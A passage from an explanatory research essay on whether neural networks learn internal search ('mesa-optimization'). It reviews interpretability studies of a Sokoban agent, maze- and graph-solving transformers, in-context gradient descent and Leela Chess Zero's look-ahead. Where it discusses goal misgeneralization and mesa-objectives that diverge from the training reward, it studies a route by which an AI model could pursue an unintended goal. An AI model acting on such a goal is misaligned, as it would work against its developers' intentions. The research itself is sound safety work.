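If the path channels store the plan, the agent should do much worse without their memory. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced what these channels had accumulated during a level with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, so those channels also hold something useful from earlier steps. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3%.

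The researchers also edited channels according to their labels, to see whether they could make the agent take a different move. They tried this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with the 2024 probes.

| What they edited | Agent took another move as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
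| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The very high scores for the next-move channels are unsurprising, since these channels feed the output almost directly. The box channels are better evidence for the account because they affect the move only through the plan. The agent channels scored lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels have no effect during those moves.

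Tests on 512 levels also supported the pruning mechanism. The researchers found moments when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative number, and made that number positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions, such as making directions compete.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of path channel and extension kernel. Most also showed the same pattern of competition between directions, so these features are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In the original network, the competition appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, in a different phase of training from the extension kernels. Hubinger and colleagues had worried that a large part of a search might need to be in place before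 any of it improved the score. The separate phases suggest that in this case the search could form in pieces.

The account also explained why the network solved a 20 × 20 version of the level with the fork but not the 30 × 30 or 40 × 40 version. The numbers along a trail faded with distance. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the path channels by 1.2, without any retraining, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4 instead, the plan on a level of that size got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic. The fix works only within a narrow range, but it shows that the researchers had found the weights that limit how far a plan can reach.

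### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They use the word "agentic" to distinguish their claim from an earlier one, that transformers are mesa-optimizers because they fit straight lines to examples in their prompt. The distinction is reasonable, because the Sokoban network acts in a world over many steps. Whether the network is an optimizer depends on whether it meets the three parts of Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

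The network meets the first part of the definition, a space of options. Rival routes for the same box are active at the same time, and the agent can carry out only one of them. The routes are often fragments on one shared board, with separate routes for each box, rather than a list of complete plans. The definition allows this because it does not specify how a system must store its options.

The evidence for the second part, a search whose comparisons affect the action, is also good. Competition between directions determines which route survives, and removing the weights behind that competition stops the network from choosing. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about an earlier FAR.AI project that led to the Sokoban work, called a network that uses the dead-end method "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The Sokoban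 network goes further, since it holds two workable routes and picks one, while the maze network only deletes squares. However, the Sokoban network only makes local comparisons between the strengths of directions on a square, and no part of it ranks whole solutions to the level.

The third part, an explicitly represented objective, is the hardest to establish. The 2025 paper argues that the path channels also serve as a value function, which in ordinary planning programs is a separate estimate of how good a position or plan is. Each number in a path channel represents a push in a particular direction, and its size determines whether that push stays in the plan. A signal from a dead end lowers the number, and a connection to a stronger trail raises it. The experiment with the wall showed that changing the number changes which route the network chooses, so the number does work as a score.

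However, the goal of getting boxes onto targets is spread over the channels that mark targets, the weights that start trails beside them and the signals that stop trails when they arrive, rather than recorded in a separate place. Taufeeque and colleagues did not find the separate evaluation that the 2024 probe had looked for, and concluded that the plan's own strength serves as the evaluation. The change from "no explicit search" to "mesa-optimizer" thus came partly from new evidence about competition and pruning, and partly from a broader idea of what counts as a value. Their slides for the 2026 conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe their finding as "sort of a value function" and still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

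The Sokoban network has an explicit objective if the term covers anything inside the network that scores options and decides between them, but the evidence does not show that it has a criterion that can be distinguished from the plans it judges. Hubinger and colleagues' wording does not settle whether an explicit objective requires such a criterion. Whether anyone could give the network a different goal is a separate experimental question.

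### Whether the squares on the way are subgoals

In the A\* search of the twelve-square maze, the program could rate a square as promising before finding any route from it to the exit. The Sokoban network mostly seems to evaluate squares differently. A square gains strength when a trail reaches it and loses strength if the trail fails further on. This is a kind of evaluation, because the network drops a partial route based on where it leads. But the known mechanism mostly connects squares and then removes connections that fail, without estimating in advance how useful each square would be.

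The way trails grow hints at something closer to A\*. When a box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, trails tend to grow towards them instead of spreading in every direction. A rough estimate of distance would have this effect, but Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain the tendency.

The more important subgoals in Sokoban are probably the placements of whole boxes. Getting one box onto a target is useful only if the others can still reach theirs, so a player has to judge the position that each placement would create. The agent seems to do this to some extent, since extra computing time makes it delay a placement that would block the level. The reverse-engineering explains how the network finds a route for one box much better than how it chooses which box to move first. Search with subgoal evaluation therefore fits the network's handling of routes only loosely, and the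 mechanism that determines the order of the boxes is still unknown.

### A score that ignores length

The network loses 0.1 points per step, so a perfect planner would count steps. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the strengths in the path channels do not measure length. They tested this by writing two unfinished routes for one box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, because its straight final stretch reached the target with greater strength. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network kept the shorter one.

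The agent seems to favor a strong connection made early. On an ordinary level, this usually selects the shorter route, because all the trails start growing at the same time and gain one square per round. The agent therefore behaves as if it cared about length, although its scores don't represent length. Choosing the longer route in the experiment would reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points for the six extra pushes, which is small compared with the 11 or so points for solving a level. The paper describes this departure from the reward as benign.

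It is less clear that the departure concerns the objective. Breadth-first search keeps no score for length either, but it favours short routes because of the order in which it explores squares, and few people would conclude that it is indifferent to length. The paper attributes the network's preference for short routes to the extension kernels. If the objective includes what those kernels do, the network prefers short routes, and the experiment disrupted its method of finding them by giving one route a head start. If the objective is only what the path channels encode, the network has a slightly wrong objective that normally leads to the right behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between a mesa-objective and the search that serves it is hard to apply here because the network uses the same numbers for both.

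The network does have an output that estimates future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it counts the squares in the plan. Training used this output to judge how well moves had turned out, but the agent does not use it to choose moves. So although the output probably tracks plan length, it does not directly affect which route the agent takes.

"Benign" also applies only to the difference the researchers measured. Unlike in the maze with red doors, they did not train a network on levels where some other feature always coincided with the targets and then test it on levels where the two were separate. The Sokoban network is therefore a possible example of a mesa-optimizer, but not of one that competently pursues a harmful or unintended goal.

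### How far the result extends

The reverse-engineering is partial. The agent sometimes moves one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when the agent switches. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change which plan wins for no apparent reason. Some of the unlabeled channels matter on difficult levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues call them heuristics. Even this network probably combines a search with learned rules that nobody has identified.

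The detailed account of the mechanism covers one architecture, the DRC, and one game, Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning by a DRC in a simplified version of Pac-Man and by a ResNet in Sokoban, but neither result includes a comparable account of the weights. The DRC's grid made the mechanism unusually easy to find, because the network stores each part of a plan at the grid position of the square it concerns. This design probably also made the mechanism easier to learn, since the same local rule can extend a route anywhere on the board.

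The Sokoban network refutes the strong claim that model-free training never produces anything like search. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between Wentworth's and Vendrov's views. The levels vary endlessly, an early mistake can make a level unsolvable, and the network can apply the same weights repeatedly, so Wentworth's arguments apply fully and Vendrov's objection about fixed depth is at its weakest. A transformer has no such loop within a forward pass, and usually no internal grid that matches the layout of the problem.

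## Whether transformers can learn to search: mazes and graphs

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, such as words or, in these experiments, the names of squares. The transformer stores a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and then the layer updates each token's numbers. Unlike the Sokoban network, a transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass, so a ten-step search needs ten layers unless one layer can cover several steps.

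A transformer that writes its answer token by token gets a new forward pass for each token, but this is of limited help in a maze without loops, because the first turn has to be right. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* points out that a network with fewer layers than the route has steps must handle several steps at once, perhaps by treating the corridor between two forks as a single step. The 2023 post also predicted that a network that had learned to search would cope better with larger mazes, and with other kinds of maze, than one that relied on heuristics.

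### A map inside the network

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, reported results from this project. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network has to write out the shortest route. Their best network, nicknamed jirpy, has 12 layers and about 9.6 million weights. Its training mazes were densely connected only within 6 × 6 squares. They tested it on 256 new mazes of each kind:

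| Mazes | Exactly the expected route | No walls crossed | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, no loops | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| 6 × 6, some loops | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100% |
| 7 × 7, no loops | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% |

Loops did little harm, and the 70.7% is a lower bound because a maze with loops can have several shortest routes. Adding one row and column did much more harm. In at least two thirds of the 7 × 7 mazes, the network reached the target by going through walls. This looks like the reverse of goal misgeneralization, since the goal carried over to the new mazes but the skill did not. However, every training route ended at the target, so the network might only have learned to finish with the target's name.

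Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained probes on jirpy's activations at one token, the marker just before the route. The probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from this token alone, most accurately at the second layer. In a smaller network, the researchers found an attention head that mostly copied information from squares one open step away from the current one. They left causal tests to later work.

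Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, ran such tests on two six-layer networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Terry had one feature for each connection between two squares. Stan had two, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. The researchers then switched features on or off, using 200 examples for each connection, and checked whether the network wrote the correct route for the altered maze. Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never worked.

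These interventions show that the networks use their maps, which the probes could not show, but not how the networks get from a map to a route. A network would change its route when a new opening appeared on its map whether it searched, removed dead ends or followed rules of thumb, so neither study found search.

Stan's failures also weaken the 2023 prediction as a test. Stan learned a separate code for each position in its input, so it failed whenever a maze's list of connections was longer than those in training. Yet it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added directly to its activations. A network could have a general method and still fail on larger mazes because of how it encodes them.

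### Larger mazes without search

The prediction is also questionable in the other direction, because a method that compares no routes can work on mazes much larger than those it was trained on. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied networks that do have a loop. One of them, DT-Net, was trained only on pictures of mazes 9 pixels square. With 3,000 rounds of computation, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99 × 99.

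Other changes to the mazes made the model less accurate. The start was a dead end in every training maze. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several ways out, like b2 in the twelve-square maze, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and running the model for more than 30 rounds did not help.

DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops suggest that it works by removing dead ends. Suppose the twelve-square maze had a second gap in its upper wall, between d2 and d3. The exit would then be three steps away going right and five going left. Removing dead ends would delete the bottom row but keep both routes, because every remaining square has two neighbours. DT-Net makes the same kind of mistake, failing to single out the shorter route. Across 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, its output matched that of the dead-end method 98.8% of the time,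 including where that method was wrong. The match is imperfect because DT-Net has difficulty when the start has several ways out, and the dead-end method does not.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures. That fits the behaviour if the goal is to show whatever remains after removing dead ends, which in a maze without loops is the shortest route. But the network does not need to represent that goal or use it to compare routes, so this is a wrong behavioural objective without a mesa-objective. Training on a few mazes with loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but it made the networks worse at generalizing to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match them to any known algorithm.

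### Covering many steps in few layers

A maze is an example of a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). A transformer can search a graph faster than one step per layer by merging routes. Suppose each square in a maze stores the squares it can reach in one step. If each square then adds what those squares have stored, it covers two steps. A second round of merging covers four steps, and a third covers eight, which is enough for the five-step route in the twelve-square maze.

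After 20 rounds, merging covers more than a million steps. This weakens Vendrov's claim that 50 sequential steps are far too few for a maze with a million junctions. However, merging needs more memory in exchange for fewer sequential steps. If the model has to record which junctions can be reached from each of the million, the records have up to a trillion entries, while Vendrov's example allowed 100 kilobytes.

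Saparov and colleagues found this merging in small transformers (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024). The networks were given a start node, a goal node and a graph with one-way edges and no cycles, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers altered individual attention weights and parts of the input to trace which information each layer combined. Merging accounted for almost all the examples they checked in successfully trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

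This procedure covers alternative paths and takes its goal from the input, but it doesn't evaluate subgoals. It extends the set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph, regardless of how promising the node is, so it resembles breadth-first search from every node at once.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a different procedure in a six-layer network that finds paths in trees, which are graphs whose branches never rejoin. The network starts at the goal and moves one level up the tree per layer. If the goal is more than five edges away, it also works upwards from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If the path is still incomplete, it makes an informed guess. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so the network finds the intermediate nodes without comparing them with alternatives.

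Other transformers seem to score each possible next step without exploring beyond it. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) examines a one-layer network that has learned a list of numbers for each node. Multiplying the goal's list by a possible next node's list gives a score that tends to be higher when the two nodes are closer, much like the distance estimate in A\*. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), Cohen, Gromov and colleagues trained two-layer networks to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to ten nodes. The representations they found inspired an approximate algorithm that also picks nodes greedily by their position in a learned space, though the networks may not follow it exactly.

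A\* explores several routes and also scores the unfinished ones. None of these studies found a transformer that does both within a forward pass.

### When training finds the algorithm

Training may not find weights that carry out a search, even if such weights exist. Saparov and colleagues obtained near-perfect networks only with carefully balanced data. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on these did badly on longer paths. Training on an even mix of distances up to 20 steps solved this problem. But a network trained on distances up to 12 steps could handle only up to 14, apparently because it merged smaller sets than it could have. Training also succeeded less often on larger graphs, and using larger networks did not reliably help.

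The short paths in the mix matter because they let training build the method gradually. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed them in *The Depth Ceiling* by training each network on a single branch length. They used star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave a central node, and the network had to name the first node on the branch that ends at the target. A small eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and extra layers did not change this. Much larger language models got only a few steps further. In the failed runs with longer branches, the network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing a branch, and then memorised the training graphs.

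Hubinger and colleagues had suspected this obstacle, in which part of a search does not improve the score until the rest is in place. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer networks had learned to look much further ahead when trained on a mix of distances, so depth itself was not the difficulty.

Examples that are too hard can also push training towards heuristics. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to identify which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this perfectly if no shortest path is longer than 3ᴸ steps, which is nine steps for two layers. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on similar graphs. But they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate ten-node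 chains, even though no path in these graphs is longer than nine steps.

The failure comes from a heuristic based on counting edges. Two nodes with many edges each are probably connected in a random graph, so the heuristic scores well. In the simplified transformer, training graphs within the nine-step limit strengthen the real algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit strengthen the heuristic, because it sometimes solves them and the algorithm cannot. When Ye and colleagues left these graphs out of the training data, standard transformers learned the algorithm too. The diversity model predicts that more varied tasks favour search, and these results add the condition that the network must have enough capacity to solve most of the tasks by searching.

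The training objective also matters. Suppose a network is trained to write the whole path along a star graph, one node at a time. During training it sees the correct nodes so far, so after the first node it only has to follow the only edge leading onwards. It can get almost every token right without learning to choose a branch. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary next-token training fails on star graphs with two paths for this reason, whereas training to predict several future tokens at once succeeds.

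### Search written out token by token

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing down its search. In depth-first search, it follows one branch until it can go no further, returns to the last fork with an untried branch, and takes that branch. If it went right first in the twelve-square maze, it would write the six squares to the dead end, six more to get back to b2, and then the five squares to the exit.

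Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers can do this compactly. They measure size by multiplying the number of attention heads, the length of each token's vector, and the precision of the numbers in it. On densely connected graphs with N nodes, one layer needs a size of at least the order of N², while two layers need only about N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is a million versus about ten thousand.

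In their construction, the first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the start and end of every edge are stored together. The second layer has two heads. One gives a high score to each node that the current node leads to, but cancels the score of any node already in the written trace. The other gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one. The network moves to the node with the highest score, so it goes forward if it can and backtracks if it can't. The target doesn't affect these scores and only determines when the search stops.

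Extra layers can make the target count. Before each move, a network with k layers, for k of at least 3, can test whether an unvisited neighbour lies on a path that reaches the target within L steps of the current node:

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}: \qquad k=3 \Rightarrow L=2, \qquad k=6 \Rightarrow L=9, \qquad k=10 \Rightarrow L=129$$

The horizon grows so fast because each added layer doubles the distance that the test covers from the neighbour, by much the same merging as before. Here the network tests whether intermediate states lead to the goal, which is closer to subgoal evaluation than merging alone, but the test only gives a yes or no. In the twelve-square maze, a five-layer network at b2 has a horizon of five steps. Only a2 passes, so the network goes the right way. A six-layer network has a horizon of nine steps, and c2 passes as well, because the exit is six steps from c2 by way of b2. The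 network then takes whichever of the two comes first in a fixed order, which might be c2. Ma and Sojoudi therefore do not claim that a longer horizon gives the shortest path or a similar gain in search speed.

Their training result covers only the two-layer network. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, chose the starting weights carefully, and trained the rest on correct depth-first moves in one small graph whose nodes they renamed at random. They proved that gradient descent, idealised as a continuous process, then reduces the error towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the network eventually gave valid moves in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs.

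The curriculum consists of search traces, so training directly rewards each move of a search. In the case that matters for mesa-optimization, training rewards results, and the network has to come up with search by itself. Each forward pass selects one move and the written tokens record where the search has been, so the search doesn't happen within a single pass. When Saparov and colleagues trained entire networks on similar traces, three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew.

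### Optimization without subgoals

A separate line of research uses "mesa-optimization" for something that involves no route-finding. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) applied the term to transformers that fit a model to the examples in their prompt. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item s is roughly the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix. Every sequence has a new matrix, so the network has to estimate it from the items so far. The proposed mesa-objective is the total squared error of an estimate Φ:

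$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

When the sequence consists of single numbers, Φ is the number that each term is multiplied by to predict the next. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the best value of Φ is 2, which predicts 8. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the prediction rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent, and single-layer networks learned almost exactly this computation.

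Deeper networks appear to use a faster variant that also rescales the data as it goes. The errors of standard transformers closely match those of this variant, and probes of these transformers find the expected intermediate quantities. This is good evidence, but less direct than reading the algorithm from the weights.

The process is iterative and has a definite objective, so it arguably meets the three-part definition. The options are possible values of Φ, and each step moves to a better one, but none of these values is a subgoal. A multiplier of 1.5 is already a complete, if poor, answer, whereas d2 in the maze is worth reaching only for what can be reached from it. The network therefore never has to evaluate whether 1.5 leads to a solution, and it has no branches to drop.

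Even so, this kind of mesa-objective can fit the training task but cause errors on a new one. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks lists of separate examples, each an input followed by its answer. In the training sequences, every item helps to predict the next, so the networks had learned to pair each token with its successor. On the new lists, they also paired each answer with the unrelated input that followed, and fitted their internal model to both kinds of pair. Inserting a specially trained token between examples considerably reduced the error.

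## Which decides when search and heuristics disagree: chess

In thousands of chess positions, look-ahead and heuristics favour different moves, so researchers can use chess to study which of them decides what a network does. The network they have studied most closely is from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The full program pairs this network with a hand-written tree search, but the researchers mostly studied the network with the search switched off.

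Without the search, Leela's network picks a move in a single forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its policy head scores each move from the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot using a slightly smaller policy network without search reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. That is clearly weaker than the best humans but far stronger than most amateurs.

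### Training on the results of a search

Leela's training games come from self-play with the tree search switched on. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how this works. Before each move, the search explores possible continuations many times over. At every position it passes through, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

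P(a) is the probability the policy head gives the move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried it. Q(a) is the average assessment, mostly by the value head, of the positions the search has reached through that move, and c sets how much weight goes to moves the search has rarely tried. The search therefore begins with moves the policy head favours and then concentrates on those with a high Q(a). If it spends 600 of 800 visits on a knight move, the training target for that move is 75%. Training adjusts the policy head to predict these shares of visits and the value head to predict the result of the game. Jenner and colleagues explain that the network in these studies learned this way from games played by an earlier model.

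Leela is therefore weaker evidence that search arises unprompted than the Sokoban network is. The Sokoban agent received only rewards, while Leela was trained on positions labeled with the outcome of a search. Training a network to predict what a search will find encourages it to compute some of the same things. But the targets contain only the final shares, not the lines that the search examined. Leela's network therefore had to develop its own way of looking ahead, unlike a network trained on Ma and Sojoudi's data, which spelled out every step of a search.

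### Finding a later move inside the network

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions where it would be most useful. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a much smaller network could solve. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and in which the opponent had one obvious reply. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

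The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's choice. They then copied the activations of one square from the altered position into a run on the original. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers expected large effects from the altered square and the square where the first move lands. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

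One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Its attention pattern consists of 4,096 numbers, one for each ordered pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues set the number for this pair to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along knight, bishop or rook moves, and seem to compute what a piece could do after the third move. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking information from the third move's landing square in the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

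A probe also predicted the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents a specific later move and uses it to choose its current move. But the puzzles were selected to require look-ahead, so the results do not show how much look-ahead matters in ordinary play.

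### Whether the network compares lines

A network can represent the line it will play without comparing that line with others. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one line per puzzle. In a podcast interview, *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner described two algorithms that would fit the results. The network might start from a desirable checkmate and work out how to prepare it, or it might evaluate each possible first move by what could follow. The group had briefly tried a few positions in which either of two moves led to mate. Blocking one move left the value head's assessment high, while blocking both made it collapse. This suggests that the assessment is based on the better of the two lines, but the group never tested this systematically.

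Jenner also told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often spoiled the network's play, but that random changes could do similar damage. The group had not shown that inserting a different future move led the network to prepare for it. Researchers had redirected the Sokoban agent by changing its plan, so the evidence from chess is weaker in this respect.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they did only somewhat better than on a random network. The same attention head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square a piece has just reached, whether this happens at the start of the line or two moves later.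 This suggests a reusable mechanism more than a separate rule for each depth.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each leading to a different third move. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is the closest published evidence that Leela weighs alternatives by their consequences, but Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

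In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the LessWrong user p.b. argued that Leela relies on learned patterns rather than search. A network could learn to recognise a combination several moves long, including which squares the pieces must be able to reach, without having a general procedure for working out new combinations. p.b. reasoned that if Leela chose a move because it had found a forced mate, the value head should predict a win. On composed chess problems, the predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% when the network found the first move of a mate and about 30% when it missed it. One of Jenner's group replied that these problems were so hard that many of the correct first moves were probably lucky. Sandmann and colleagues used easier puzzles, chosen much as Jenner and colleagues chose theirs, and found that the predicted chance of winning averaged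 63% when the network played the right move. The value head therefore detects many of these wins, though a good set of learned patterns could have the same effect.

### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens to the right move between the middle of the network and its output. They adapted the logit lens, a method of reading a network's provisional answer from an intermediate layer. Each layer of Leela updates the activations h in two steps, first by attention and then by a feed-forward step that processes each square separately:

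$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell\big), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\alpha h'_\ell + \mathrm{FeedForward}_\ell\big)$$

Norm rescales the activations, and α is a constant. To read layer k, the researchers kept the rescaling in every later layer but set the attention and feed-forward terms to zero, then passed the result to the policy head. This gives a probability for every legal move, as if the network had stopped computing at layer k.

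The network never plays from these readings, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether they were meaningful by entering them in a tournament as separate players. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the rating was 351 before the first layer, 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13. The complete network reached 2,268. Deeper readings also reorder the moves instead of growing steadily more confident in one choice.

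In one puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing a piece on f1 with the queen, which gives check. If White takes the queen, Black mates on the next move. Every other first move loses for Black. The table follows four of Black's moves through the network.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
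| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

At layer 0, nearly all the probability goes to the queen's four possible captures, so the winning move's early lead probably reflects a general bias toward captures. Layer 12, which contains the attention head that carries information back from the third move, separates the winning capture from one that merely gives away the queen. In the last two layers, the winning move's probability drops from 88.3% to 5.8%, and the network retreats its queen to c8 instead. Stockfish, another strong chess program, estimates that this leaves Black about five pawns behind. The remaining 5.8% still depends on look-ahead, because it fell to 1.0% when the researchers set the single attention number between the two landing squares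 to zero.

### Thousands of forgotten solutions

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in its output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required that the network find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while the network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed similar filters.

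An intermediate layer might favour the right move because of a crude heuristic, as layer 0 apparently did above. Captures make up 77.9% of the correct first moves in these puzzles, so simply favouring captures would sometimes succeed. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching and attention ablation gave the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. By the researchers' patching criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

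A stricter test checked whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. It used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top at layer 13. Zeroing the one attention number in layer 12 displaced the right move from the top in 29.9% of them, compared with only 9.8% when the other 4,095 numbers in that head were zeroed. A head in layer 13 partly duplicates the connection, and cutting both raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower limits because other routes may carry the same information. They show that the network discards solutions that depend on look-ahead in a large share of cases, but some of the 8,648 may be lucky guesses that later layers dropped.

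In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first after the last attention step and discards it only in the final feed-forward step. That step cannot bring in information from other squares, so it must be reweighing what each square already holds.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network plays. This comparison requires a separate forward pass on each resulting position. In the example, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning in the puzzle position, 99.8% after the winning capture, and 0.3% after the retreat to c8. Across all forgotten puzzles, the average is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. The value head's output therefore reflects the win once the correct move is on the board, but before that it is usually consistent with the policy head's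 choice.

### A preference for safe play

The discarded moves have a good deal in common. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the correct first moves give check. The network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety and measured it with four concepts from an older version of Stockfish: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and the threats that each side makes. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the average change that its moves would bring about:

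$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here, s is the current position, sₘ is the position after move m, and π(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives the move. If a layer gives 60% probability to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 40% to one that subtracts 20, its preference is 6 − 8 = −2. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

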